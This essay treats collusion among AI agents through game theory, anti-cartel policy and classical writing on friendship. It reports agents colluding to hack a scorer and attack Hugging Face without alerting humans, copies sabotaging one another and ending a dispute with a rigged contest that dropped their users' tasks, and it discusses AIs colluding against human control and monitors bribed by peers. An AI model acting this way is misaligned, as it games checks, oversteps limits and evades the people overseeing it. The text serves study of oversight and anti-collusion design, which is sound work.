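*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such arrangements to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The children benefit while the sociopaths fight among themselves, but that is unlikely to last once the sociopaths are able to take over. It adds that AIs would try hardest to collude when they were about to help humans secure permanent control, because they would get no later chance. In repeated-game terms,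 that moment is a known last round for the AIs' cooperation with people.

Drexler replied that the argument needs explicit premises and something close to a theorem if people are going to dismiss promising safety methods because of it. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof. He accepted that a group of twenty superintelligent AIs could include a defector, but said the question was what current training methods would produce. He also accepted that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate, but doubted that people could use them to prevent stronger ones from causing a disaster soon afterwards. Drexler thinks people could, because AIs that do limited tasks in engineering and planning could help them build strong defences first.

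Drexler also objects to treating intelligence as a kind of being. A system can do a task better than any human without having goals beyond it, and a language model can imitate many agents without having the lasting aims of any of them. This argument, like his case for systems without memory, is weaker for agents that work for days.

Yudkowsky's argument appears to need at least three premises: each AI has a stable goal that collusion would serve, each gains more by joining the others than by siding with people, and each can tell whether the others will do their part. Program equilibrium shows that the third is possible in principle when agents can read each other's code. In practice, AIs that are kept apart may know less about each other than their developers do, who can run the same model thousands of times and watch what it does. But an AI whose partner is a copy of itself can predict what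 the partner will do by asking what it would do in the partner's place.

### Copies that worked together

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on the same unreleased OpenAI research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given each agent a hacking exercise to solve alone. Many of the exercises were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents given one of these looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. A general method would have helped all of them, so their interests largely coincided, as the agents' interests did in the checking game that Luo and colleagues studied.

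METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Most had several reasons:

- 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts.
- 25 were following another agent's assignment or a division of labour.
- 21 wanted to help their peers, strengthen the group or return a favour.

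These labels suggest that most of the agents expected the attack to help with their own tasks, but METR did not have time to check the labels in detail.

But self-interest doesn't explain everything the agents did. An agent that cared only about its own score would have let the others do the risky work and then used the results. METR noticed no free-riding of this kind. Agents regularly shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and explicit trades were rare. Some ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own exercise.

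One of these agents faced almost exactly the Foole's choice. It had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its chance of passing, then tried to put it off. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent would have little or no future with the group after the experiment, so it had no reputation to protect. It noted its reluctance to throw away its remaining budget, but also mentioned fairness, and apparently decided to go ahead, though METR could not confirm that it did. It also had less to lose by then, because it believed an earlier mistake had already spoiled most of its chances.

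The agents did little to verify who they were dealing with. Some began signing their messages to prove who wrote them, but only on the fifth day after the main message board appeared, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name. METR counted 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the messages it could classify, excluding shared files. The agents seem to have mostly assumed that the others were on their side.

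They did not show the same loyalty to the people in charge. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part for that reason. But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise finds no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the group. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it, so few of the agents that stayed out can have done so on principle.

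Yudkowsky predicted this outcome, but for far more capable AIs. It is weaker evidence for his explanation that AIs cooperate because they have worked out what the others will do. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in some settings, which could have produced a habit of helping whoever asked. METR's data also cover only agents that used the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the data leave out those that never found the board or ignored it.

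### Copies that fought

Copies of a model cooperate much less when their instructions conflict. Anthropic put three agents running the same Claude model to work on one piece of software and told each to translate it into a different programming language. The agents started with no information about one another. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model it tested.

With every model, the agents soon concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the system and disguised their own software to protect it. Running on the same model did not help them at this stage, because each agent saw only interference and took it for hostility.

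How the fights ended depended on the model. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent forced the others out or the fight did not end. With Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. In many of these truces, the agents realized that the others were following conflicting orders. They apologized, removed their malicious code and asked a human to intervene.

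Although Mythos-class agents were more capable, they often locked out their rivals before making peace. Anthropic suspects that settling a conflict requires some ability to foresee how others will react and the judgment to stop and ask for help, and that being better at carrying out tasks doesn't guarantee either. These results come from one scenario and one company's models, so they can't show how copies of other models would behave.

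In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the dispute themselves by holding a contest over which language performed best. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own language. When it won, the losers accepted the result and gave up the work their users had asked for, though no outside party had made the contest binding. A developer who gives copies conflicting instructions to keep them from colluding therefore can't rely on the conflict to last, and the copies may end it with a deal that none of their users approved.

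## Outsiders who reward members for breaking ranks

An outsider who wants an alliance to fail can reward one of its members for betraying the others. Competition authorities do this through leniency, which spares the first cartel member that confesses while the rest still face penalties. The United States guarantees that firm immunity from criminal prosecution, and the European Union and many other governments have similar policies. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of a cartel of European truck makers. MAN revealed the cartel and so avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco got smaller reductions in their fines, depending on when and how fully they cooperated.

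### The price of a confession

Suppose two firms collude with the standard payoffs and a δ of 0.8. In each round the authorities have a 10% chance of catching them. If they are caught, each firm pays a fine of 4 and they go back to colluding. The expected fine is 0.4 a round, so colluding is worth 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 a round to each firm, or 2.6/(1 − 0.8) = 13 in all.

A firm that cheats and confesses in the same round, with full immunity, earns 5 immediately. Its partner then defects forever, so the firm earns 1 in each later round, and those rounds together are worth 4 today. The total is 9, and the cartel survives unless the firm also receives a reward above 4 for confessing.

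Immunity makes little difference here because the informer would probably have escaped the fine anyway. A firm that cheats without confessing can expect 8.6, so immunity adds 0.4. A larger fine would make cheating worthwhile, but it would have to exceed 15 without leniency, or 12 with full immunity.

The outsider must outbid the value of the future cooperation that the informer gives up. That value depends on the members' patience, on the risk of detection and on what happens after a conviction:

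| | Staying | Cheating and confessing | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 13 | 9 | above 4 |
| δ of 0.9 | 26 | 14 | above 12 |
| 30% chance of detection | 9 | 9 | above 0 |
| Conviction ends the cartel for good | 10.7 | 9 | above 1.7 |

Patience among its members holds a cartel together, but it also raises the reward an authority must pay one of them to inform. The reward needed is much smaller if the authority can keep convicted firms from colluding again.

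Leniency can also break a cartel by making its members afraid of one another. Suppose a firm thinks that its partner will cheat and confess this round with probability x, and will otherwise stay loyal for good. If the firm stays loyal and the partner confesses, it earns 0, pays the fine of 4 and gets 4 from later rounds, a total of 0. If both cheat and race to confess, each has an even chance of immunity and can expect 1 − 2 + 4 = 3. Loyalty is the better choice only while

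13(1 − x) > 9(1 − x) + 3x,

which means while x is below 57%. Without leniency the worst the partner could do is cheat, and the firm would stay loyal until x reached 81%. So leniency without any reward may be enough to break up a cartel whose members already have serious doubts about each other.

### What leniency has done to cartels

In 1993 the US Department of Justice made leniency automatic for a firm that confesses before an investigation begins. The effect is hard to measure because undetected cartels can't be counted, so a fall in convictions could mean that fewer cartels exist or that more escape. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, therefore examined how the number of discoveries changed over time. If the policy improved both detection and deterrence, discoveries should first jump, as existing cartels confess, and then fall below their old level because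 fewer new ones form. Twenty years of American cases followed that pattern. Fitting a model to them, Miller estimated that leniency raised the rate of detection by 62% and lowered the rate at which cartels formed by 59%. The pattern is good evidence that the programme worked, but the percentages depend on the model.

Bigoni, Fridolfsson, Le Coq and Spagnolo ran a laboratory experiment in which they could observe every cartel (*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, 2012). Leniency deterred people from forming cartels, but the cartels that formed anyway were more stable. Prices fell to the competitive level only when informers also received a reward. This agrees with the arithmetic above, in which immunity alone does not break up a cartel of patient members.

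The same experiment gives some support to the worry that members will use leniency against each other. Even without leniency, some people reported the cartel to punish a partner that had cheated, although they had to pay a fine themselves. Immunity removes that fine for the member who reports. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, cheating gains 2, but if the victim then reports the cartel and the cheat pays 4, cheating loses money. Two firms that will never meet again could therefore collude because each can report the other. Without immunity, the victim would also have to pay 4, so the threat to report would not be credible.

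Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2006), in *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions*, argue that moderate leniency can in this way enable some one-off illegal deals, such as bribes, that would otherwise fail. The threat to report a cheat works only if the victim reaches the authorities first. A cheat that plans ahead will confess as it cheats, so an authority helps colluders less if it gives full immunity to whoever confesses first, including cheats.

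Idowu and colleagues warn that AI agents might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. In the two-firm example, a reward of 5 exceeds the partner's fine of 4, so the pair would gain 1 from every staged confession. Raising the fine to 8 solves this. Staying in the cartel is then worth 11, a reward just above 2 is enough to break it, and a staged confession loses the pair almost 6.

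An authority could also insure defectors against punishment instead of paying informers. Idowu and colleagues describe Banerjee's (2023) proposal to do this in markets where programs set the prices. The first seller to cut its price receives a guaranteed income only if the others retaliate. In the example, any guarantee above 2 a round makes defecting worth more than 13. In theory the authority never has to pay, because all the sellers rush to cut their prices first and nobody is left to retaliate.

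### Supervisors with something to sell

An employer faces much the same problem with a supervisor who could hide what a worker has done. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) models an owner who cannot see how hard a worker's task is and hires a supervisor to find out. The supervisor sometimes finds proof and can report it or hide it.

Suppose the proof would cost the worker a bonus of 4, so the worker would pay up to 4 for the supervisor's silence. If the owner pays 3 for proof, any bribe between 3 and 4 leaves both the supervisor and the worker better off, and the owner never hears of it. To get honest reports, the owner must pay the supervisor at least what the worker would pay for silence.

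The owner can reduce the reward needed by making bribes harder to deliver. If half of a secret payment is lost in disguising it, the supervisor can receive at most 2, so a reward of 2 is enough. The owner could also cut the bonus so that the worker has less to protect, but this would give the worker less reason to work hard.

Colluders may also have trouble agreeing on a bribe. *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) studies colluders who hide information from each other as well as from the person they deceive. A worker who understates the bonus to pay a smaller bribe for silence may end up with no deal. An outsider who designs the rules can sometimes exploit this difficulty.

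If two AI systems take turns monitoring each other, the one being checked can bribe its monitor by promising to stay silent when their roles reverse. A developer who rewards honest reports has to offer the monitor more than that future silence is worth to it. Giving the systems fixed roles would prevent this exchange.

### Deals with AI systems

Some AI safety researchers want to make offers of this kind to AI systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended. The most promising partner would be a system that can scheme but is too weak to expect to gain much by it. Its developers will soon replace it, perhaps with a stronger system that has different goals. They could offer the weaker system money, or a share of future resources, in return for admitting what it wants, doing its best on safety research or reporting other systems.

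Suppose such an AI gives itself a 1% chance of taking control of everything, and would lose that chance by coming forward. If it values resources in proportion to their amount and is certain that a promised share will be delivered, any offer above 1% will tempt it. If it thinks the promise has only a 10% chance of being honoured, the offer must exceed 10%. An AI that is easier to satisfy would accept far less. If 1% of all resources would give it 90% of what it could ever want, a promise of that 1% with a 10% chance of being honoured is worth 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to it, nine times as much as its chance of taking over.

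Humans may have to compete with a later, stronger AI that could reward an early AI for its help. One clear advantage humans have is that they already exist and can negotiate, whereas the early AI would have to guess what its successor might give it.

It is hard to make the promise believable. An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot sue if the promise is broken. Its developers decide what it reads and remembers, so they could make a false offer to test its response. They could also make the same offer to thousands of fresh copies, none of which would remember the offers made to the others, and keep whatever any copy revealed.

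Advocates of such deals have several remedies in mind:

- An independent foundation could hold the money, with trustees who have a duty to represent the AI's interests. The AI would then have to trust the foundation more than the developer.
- Developers could promise to compensate an AI for anything it reveals while negotiating, even if the talks fail.
- They could pay part of the reward early and publish a record of the promises they have kept.
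- They could promise to reward any system that later turns out to have done honest work, once better tools can establish this. The AI would not have to expose itself now, but it would have to expect humans to stay in control long enough to pay.

One objection to offering an AI such a deal is that it amounts to paying a ransom, which encourages others to make threats. Advocates reply that kidnappers take hostages because people pay, whereas the AI already had the wrong goals before it was offered anything. The reply seems right about a single system, but later models will learn from texts that describe such payments, and some may ask for a deal even though they have nothing to offer. Paying only for evidence would discourage this, but an AI may be unable to prove that its goals are bad, and a confession without proof will not convince sceptics.

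Finlinson and West (2025), in *Making deals with AIs*, tried a small version of such an offer. They asked 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, five times each, to report their own misalignment, and offered $100 to be shared among the models that did. A model's share would depend on how important and convincing its evidence was, with a preference for evidence of scheming, and the model could choose how to spend the money.

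Only two models claimed a reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all five of its answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in one. They reported minor faults, such as making up facts or writing biased text on request. Gemini 2.5 Pro also cited its own wish to win the bounty as a mild form of scheming. The other models mostly denied being misaligned, though some mentioned similar faults. Finlinson and West suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic teach their models a narrower definition of "misaligned".

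Finlinson and West divided the money equally among the six answers, about $17 each, and kept their promises. They donated Gemini 2.5 Pro's share to alignment research in cryptocurrency so that anyone could check the payment. Gemini 2.0 Flash had asked for tests of its own biases, so they ran one. The model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite 68% of the time.

The money probably had little influence. A model with no hidden goal had nothing to offer in exchange, and a model with one was unlikely to give it up for $17. The models also behaved much the same in trial runs, where Finlinson and West told them that no reward would follow. The payments may prove more useful than the answers, because part of the purpose was to build a record that later models can read.

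### Deposits and informers

If AI agents put up deposits, an overseer can pay informers with the deposits of those they expose. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) design such a scheme for robots and other agents that share out paid tasks. The first colluder to report its group gets all the others' deposits, so in a group of five with deposits of 1,000 each, it collects 4,000. It must report before the group does any damage. The informer also puts down a second deposit, which it loses if the accused agents do not behave as it predicted. This discourages false accusations, which Idowu and colleagues list among the main problems with paying AI informers.

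Every agent in the tests colluded when there was no deposit. When Liu and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' answers, a deposit of 1,000 ended collusion among Gemini agents, and a deposit of 2,000 ended it among DeepSeek agents. With high randomness, only deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 brought collusion close to zero for all the models. For comparison, each task paid 100, and an honest agent earned about 7,000 in a run.

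Removing the reward raised collusion among GPT agents from 53% to 67% at a deposit of 500, and removing the informer's anonymity raised it among DeepSeek agents from 63% to 85% at a deposit of 1,000. Without a reward, collusion among DeepSeek agents rose again at very high deposits, reaching 53% at 4,000. Liu and colleagues conclude that penalties alone cannot deter collusion for long, but this rebound looks more like erratic behaviour than a response to incentives, because a larger deposit only gives an agent more to lose.

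They also report that the scheme restored the group's normal output. But in those simulations they assigned one colluder in each group to inform, so the output figures don't show that an agent would choose to inform.

Colluders could respond by requiring deposits from their own members, which an informer would forfeit to the others. A group of five would need more than 4,000 from each member to cancel the overseer's reward. Liu and colleagues rely on encryption to hide which of the ten agents sent the message, so that the colluders would not know whose deposit to take. But the colluders know that outsiders had no evidence, so the informer must be one of them. In a group of five, each betrayed member has only four suspects, and in a pair the betrayed member knows who informed.

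An overseer may have to compete for an informer's loyalty, as a demonstration with two robot arms and a robot car shows. The arms competed to collect the same blocks, and the car could obstruct either one. Without the scheme of deposits and rewards, one arm offered the car a share of its profit for obstructing the other, and the car had the arms bid against each other. After Liu and colleagues explained the scheme, the agents said they would not collude, and several looked for chances to report.

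### Rules with and without penalties

Where an overseer can see the results of collusion, it may not need an informer. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of language models ran two firms that chose how much of two products to make. Such firms can collude by dividing the market, each taking one product. Some pairs had no rules about collusion, and others received a written ban. A third group faced a program that monitored the public sales figures, issued warnings and then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round. The program could also suspend a firm, and gave credit for better behaviour. Each arrangement had 90 runs, spread over six pairings of models.

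| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average level, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The ban made little difference on average, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more under it. Penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings.

The standard payoffs suggest why such penalties can work where a fine of 4 with a 10% chance of detection does not. If the program catches colluders nine times in ten and takes 75% of their payoff of 3, colluding brings them 0.975 a round on average, slightly less than the 1 they would get by competing. The program had to act on its threat, though, imposing 427 fines and taking some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

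The program also checked for concentration and specialization, the same signs that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to measure collusion. A firm could have learned to keep those figures low while colluding in some other way, and the researchers acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this.

An instruction alone sometimes does more. In the pricing experiments of Keppo and his co-authors, telling agents not to collude brought the price close to cost. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports that a warning lowered the prices of two sellers run by DeepSeek-V3.1, but not to the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that level.

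Unlike a fixed fine, damages grow with the overcharge, so each further price increase costs the cartel more. A fine that is the same at any price gives the cartel no reason to charge less than the most profitable price. Garra takes this from an economic model by Harrington (2005), in which damages lower a cartel's long-run price and fixed fines leave it unchanged.

The best method of oversight may also differ between models. *Oversight is Not Compliance*, by Anto and Vazquez, compared logging prices, asking a seller to revise its price once, and vetoing the price. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, and requests for revision brought DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above that level under all three methods.

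In most of these experiments the rules applied from the start. Cahyono found that penalties can fail once agents have settled into collusion, so an overseer who discovers it late has a harder task.

### A participant that refuses to play along

Garra's most effective measure was a third seller that set its prices at random, which pushed the other two sellers' prices below what competing firms would charge in such a market. The two had not colluded very strongly to begin with, so a firmer cartel might have held out longer.

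An outsider might also need only one participant that ignores the cartel's threats. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) is a theoretical study of markets where AI agents compete with people. In its model, a single seller can break the collusion by following a no-regret strategy, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have. While the others hold a high price, a slightly lower one would have earned more, so the seller moves towards undercutting them. It needs no reward, and the threat of a price war doesn't deter it, because it learns from past profits and does not plan ahead.

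The cartel collapses if the other sellers defend their profits by cutting their own prices. But prices can stay high if those sellers hardly react to being undercut, like the Gemini sellers in Lee's experiments.

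## Friendships of utility and friendships of virtue

A reward for informing tempts only a member who weighs it against the value of the alliance. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle thought that good people who are friends can be certain that neither would ever wrong the other, while people who are friends for profit have no such security. He gave his reasons in Book VIII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, available in English as Standard Ebooks' *Friendship or Love*, and in Book IX, which H. Rackham translated in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics Book 9* (1934). The Greek word for friendship, *philia*, also covers the bonds between relatives, fellow citizens, travelling companions and allied states.

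### Three reasons for loving someone

The argument of Book VIII runs as follows.

1. People love only what seems to them good, pleasant or useful. A useful thing helps them get something good or pleasant, so they love it only as a means.
2. Friends wish each other well for one of these reasons, and each knows that the other does. Nobody is friends with wine, because wine can't return the feeling and it would be absurd to wish it well.
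3. There are therefore three kinds of friendship. In a friendship of utility, each person loves the other for what he gets from him. In a friendship of pleasure, each loves the other's company. In a friendship of virtue, two good people love each other for their character.
4. What people find useful or pleasant changes. When it is gone the friendship ends, because it existed only for that.
5. Good character lasts, so a friendship that rests on it lasts as long as both friends remain good.

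Friendships of virtue also bring the benefits of other friendships, since good people are useful and pleasant to each other. But such friendships are rare and take years to form. Aristotle cites a proverb that people can't know each other until they have eaten enough salt together.

Aristotle classes alliances between states as friendships of utility, because people think that states form them for advantage. According to Walt, alliances collapse because the threat behind them has changed, which is step 4 applied to states.

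Steps 4 and 5 depend on how fast needs and characters change. Two farmers who share a dam may need each other all their lives. If a shared need has a 2% chance of ending each year and a good character has a 5% chance of going bad, a bond based on the need will last 50 years on average and one based on character will last 20. Aristotle says that good people's wishes are steadfast, while bad people constantly change their minds, but he treats this as obvious.

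The argument also depends on a friendship keeping the basis it started with, and Aristotle describes an exception. When the beauty that attracted a lover fades, the friendship sometimes ends, but couples often stay friends because they have come to care for each other's character through familiarity.

### Trust and watching

An alliance can break up because one side wrongly believes the other has broken the agreement. Aristotle says that only the friendship of good people is safe from slander, because each has tested the other for years and won't believe a stranger's accusation.

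Such trust can be worth a lot. In the earlier example of a cartel with a noisy price, price wars cut each member's earnings from 3 a round to 2.43. Friends who wouldn't cheat anyway don't need price wars to deter cheating, so they could ignore a low price and keep the full 3. But someone who only seemed to be a good friend could easily exploit them.

Aristotle says that bad people each try to take more than their share of the benefits and do less than their share of the work, while spying on their neighbours to stop them doing the same. If they stop watching one another, the common interest is ruined. Stigler's cartels fit this description well.

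### Quarrels over what is owed

Friends of utility also complain the most. Suppose the giver loses 4 by doing a favour and the receiver gains 10. Any repayment between 4 and 10 leaves both better off, so they can argue over the amount. The receiver says the favour was a small matter for the giver and easy to get elsewhere, while the giver says it was the best he had. Aristotle argues that good friends don't quarrel this way because each wants to do the other good, so whoever gives more has got what he wanted.

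Partners who fix their terms in advance have less to dispute. The worst quarrels arise when someone gives as a friend would, without specifying terms, and later asks for as much or more in return. Aristotle advises people to find out at the start who is offering them a service and on what terms. If the two sides can't agree on a price afterwards, he would let the receiver set it at what the service seemed worth beforehand. He notes that some states gave creditors no legal way to recover such debts, so the parties had to uphold these agreements without the courts.

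Levenstein and Suslow's study of cartels supports Aristotle. Failed bargaining ended more of the cartels than cheating did, and cartels with a fixed rule for compensating members were much less likely to break down.

### When good friends should part

A friendship of virtue can also end if one friend becomes bad. Aristotle thinks it is perhaps impossible to go on loving such a friend, because only what is good is lovable. It would also be wrong, since people grow like their friends. But while the friend can still reform, a good person has a stronger duty to help him recover his character than to help him with money, and should end the friendship only when he can no longer reform.

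Friends may also grow apart without either becoming a worse person. If one of two childhood friends matures and the other still thinks like a boy, they no longer enjoy the same things and can't remain friends. Aristotle says that former friends still deserve some kindness for the sake of their past friendship, unless extreme wickedness caused the break.

Aristotle's good person forgives a friend's curable faults but leaves an incurably wicked friend, even if the friendship is still profitable. This is almost the reverse of grim trigger, in which a player ends the arrangement after one defection but stays with a wicked partner who keeps the agreement.

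### Honour among thieves

Plato, who taught Aristotle, had asked how bad people manage to cooperate. In the *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Thrasymachus claims that injustice is stronger than justice. Socrates gets him to admit that a city, an army or a gang of thieves could achieve nothing together if its members wronged one another. Socrates then argues that injustice produces hatred and factions, so thieves who succeed must have some justice among themselves.

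The argument shows that successful thieves mostly refrain from robbing one another, but not that justice restrains them. A note by Shorey gives the philosopher John Locke's answer, that thieves keep such rules only for convenience. Grim trigger could sustain these rules, because thieves who expect to carry out many more robberies together have a reason to share the loot honestly, even if none of them cares about justice.

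The two explanations lead to different predictions about the last job. A merely prudent thief will take all the money if he can get away with it, while one with some sense of justice will still share it. Plato offers no evidence about which kind of thief is more common.

If he is right, outsiders have little reason to welcome the thieves' honesty, because it makes the gang better at robbing them. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face may be an example, since they readily helped one another.

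### Bonds that outgrow their origin

The Roman statesman Cicero strengthened Aristotle's conclusion in *De Amicitia* (translated in 1923), in which a character called Laelius talks about his dead friend Scipio. Laelius argues that if advantage held friendships together, they would end once it was gone, but real friendships are eternal because they come from nature, which never changes. He adds that if people made friends out of need, the neediest would make the best friends. Instead, he says, the most self-sufficient people value friendship most, and he and Scipio did not need each other.

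Calling such friendships "eternal" is too strong, as Laelius goes on to show. He reports Scipio's view that nothing is harder than keeping a friendship to the end of life. Politics divides friends, and age and misfortune change their characters. Most people fall out over money, while the best people fall out over public office and glory. Friends who never wanted anything from each other can still become enemies if both want something that only one can have.

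The followers of Epicurus, a Greek philosopher born about 40 years after Aristotle, had a different problem. They held that only pleasure is good in itself, so they had to explain why anybody would make sacrifices for a friend. An Epicurean speaker in Cicero's *De Finibus* reports three answers from his school:

- Nobody can live safely and happily without friends, and nobody can keep friends without loving them as much as himself.
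- People first seek each other out for pleasure, but familiarity then makes them love each other for their own sake. People grow fond of places, dogs and horses in the same way.
- Wise people make a pact to love their friends no less than themselves.

Only the answer from familiarity threatens Aristotle's step 4, because a bond that began for advantage may no longer depend on it. Suppose that each year a useful alliance has a 5% chance of ceasing to be useful and a 10% chance of producing real attachment. Attachment will then come first about two times in three. An alliance that has been useful for decades is therefore more likely to survive the end of its usefulness than one that has been useful for a year.

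It is uncertain whether Epicurus himself thought friendship was worth choosing for its own sake. One saying in his *Vatican Sayings* (translated in 2010) calls every friendship an excellence in itself, though friendship begins in mutual advantage. Many editors change one Greek word so that the saying calls friendship worth choosing for its own sake. Brown (1998) argues in *Epicurus, Sententia Vaticana XXIII* that Epicurus did not hold this view, though later Epicureans may have.

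Another saying holds that friends are useful less for their help than for the confidence that they would help. Like an insurance policy, such a friend provides security even when nobody needs him. This benefit outlasts any single favour because it continues as long as the future is uncertain.

Cicero replies that a friendship founded on advantage will end when leaving it becomes more advantageous. Someone who stays loyal only to avoid disgrace will secretly wish his friend dead, because that would release him. If usefulness is the measure, Cicero adds, a productive farm is worth more than the closest friend. He welcomes the appeal to familiarity as a concession, because anyone who makes it admits that people sometimes act without expecting any pleasure.

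That is a good objection to the Epicurean theory of pleasure, but it does not show that friendships formed for advantage must end when the advantage does. If people can come to love a useful friend for his own sake, some of these friendships will outlast the advantage.

The Epicureans also said that a wise man would sometimes die for his friend. O'Keefe (2001), in *Is Epicurean Friendship Altruistic?*, points out that such claims are hard to reconcile with their view that everyone pursues his own pleasure. One Epicurean saying, partly reconstructed by editors, gives a self-interested reason for loyalty, which is that a man who betrayed his friend would be troubled for the rest of his life. Such guilt can deter cheating even in the last round, when nobody else can punish it. For example, a man who gains 2 by cheating but loses 3 to guilt ends up worse off than if he had cooperated.

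### Whether useful friends wish each other well

Aristotle defines friends as people who wish each other well, and people commonly hold that they must do so for the friend's own sake. But he also says that friends of utility care for each other only for what they get. Scholars disagree about whether these people meet his definition at all, and the answer affects what he should expect when the benefit stops.

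John Cooper argued in 1977 that friends of utility wish each other well for the other's sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Friendship*, he took "because he is useful" to describe the cause of this goodwill, not its purpose. A merchant may come to wish his supplier well because the supplier has served him reliably for years. This motive depends at least as much on past service as on future benefit, so it need not vanish when the supplier retires. Telser's test omits this motive because it counts only future gains.

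In Book IX, Aristotle says that friendships of utility and pleasure do not arouse goodwill, which counts strongly against this reading. He argues that returning a favour only fulfils an obligation, and that wishing a benefactor well in the hope of more favours is really goodwill towards oneself.

Walker (1979), in *Aristotle's Account of Friendship in the "Nicomachean Ethics"*, takes a middle position. He holds that friends of utility satisfy the definition only in a qualified way, because each wishes the other well only in the respect that makes the other useful. A merchant with this kind of goodwill wants his supplier's business to prosper but may not care whether the supplier is happy at home.

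Even if Cooper is right, goodwill may not be enough to make people act. Kim, in *Is Aristotelian Friendship Disinterested?*, points to Aristotle's remark that spectators feel goodwill towards athletes but would not go to any trouble to help them. On this reading, the merchant might wish his retired supplier well and still refuse to lend him money.

Kim also questions whether friends of virtue are as selfless as they seem. When Aristotle says that they love each other for themselves, Kim takes him to mean that they love each other's virtue, which a person can lose. They value a friend's virtue partly because it helps them act well, and acting well is the main part of their own happiness. If so, a friendship of virtue also rests on a shared benefit, which lasts longer because it consists of living well together.

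### Telling the kinds apart

While the benefit lasts, a useful friend and a good friend may do the same things. Tarquin, the last king of Rome, is supposed to have said that he did not learn which friends were true until he was in exile and could no longer reward or punish anyone. Cicero tells the story to show that tyrants have few true friends.

An observer can learn something earlier, but only from occasions when helping is against the ally's interest. Suppose an ally is equally likely to be a good friend or a useful one. Ten years of help that also served the ally's interest would not change those odds. Now suppose that the ally can expect to lose more than it gains by helping once, and that a good friend would help anyway with probability 0.9 and a useful one with probability 0.1. If the ally helps, the probability that it is a good friend rises from 50% to 90%.

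Ancient writers suggest other signs. Cicero thinks that true friends don't keep an exact balance of credits and debits. Epicurus says that a friend doesn't constantly seek help, but doesn't treat help as separate from friendship either. Cicero also reports Scipio's contempt for the maxim that we should love as if we might one day hate. Somebody who expects his friend to become an enemy will want him to make mistakes, because each one could be useful later.

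A patient cheat can imitate all of these signs, at least while doing so requires little sacrifice. Aristotle says that a man who pretends to love another for his character is worse than a counterfeiter, because he fakes something more valuable than money. Gauthier's and Frank's arguments depend on this pretence being difficult.

### Why help is scarcest when most needed

Patience explains much of what looks like devotion. With the standard payoffs and a δ of 0.9, continued cooperation earns 2 points more than mutual defection in every later round, for a discounted total of 18. A purely self-interested agent would therefore sacrifice up to 18 points now to keep its partner, and could stay loyal for decades. This fits Aristotle's view that useful friends remain friends for as long as they are useful.

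But this loyalty depends on the partner's prospects. If the partner falls ill and has only one chance in ten of recovering, their future cooperation is worth 1.8 instead of 18, which is less than even the ordinary gain of 2 from cheating.

In *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox* (1996), the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides compared helping a friend to lending money. Bankers prefer to lend to people who will repay them, but those who need money most are often the worst risks. A person who is injured, ill or starving likewise needs help most when he is least likely to return it. If our ancestors had helped only good risks, friends would have deserted each other in every serious emergency.

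Tooby and Cosmides proposed that evolution favoured people who became hard to replace. Suppose a sick partner is worth 18 to an agent if it recovers, and that helping lowers the agent's payoff by 5 but raises the partner's chance of recovery from 10% to 60%. If nobody could take the partner's place, helping brings the agent half of 18 on average, or 9, which is more than the 5 it gives up, so it should help. If a newcomer could provide 14 of the 18, the partner's recovery adds only 4. Helping then brings just 2 on average, and the agent does better to let the partner die.

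This would explain why people want friends to value them for qualities that few others have, and why they care so much about who would stand by them in trouble. It may also explain why a friend who insists on repaying every favour immediately seems distant, since that is how strangers trade. The process can reinforce itself. If my death would be a great loss to you, you have a reason to protect me, which makes you harder for me to replace.

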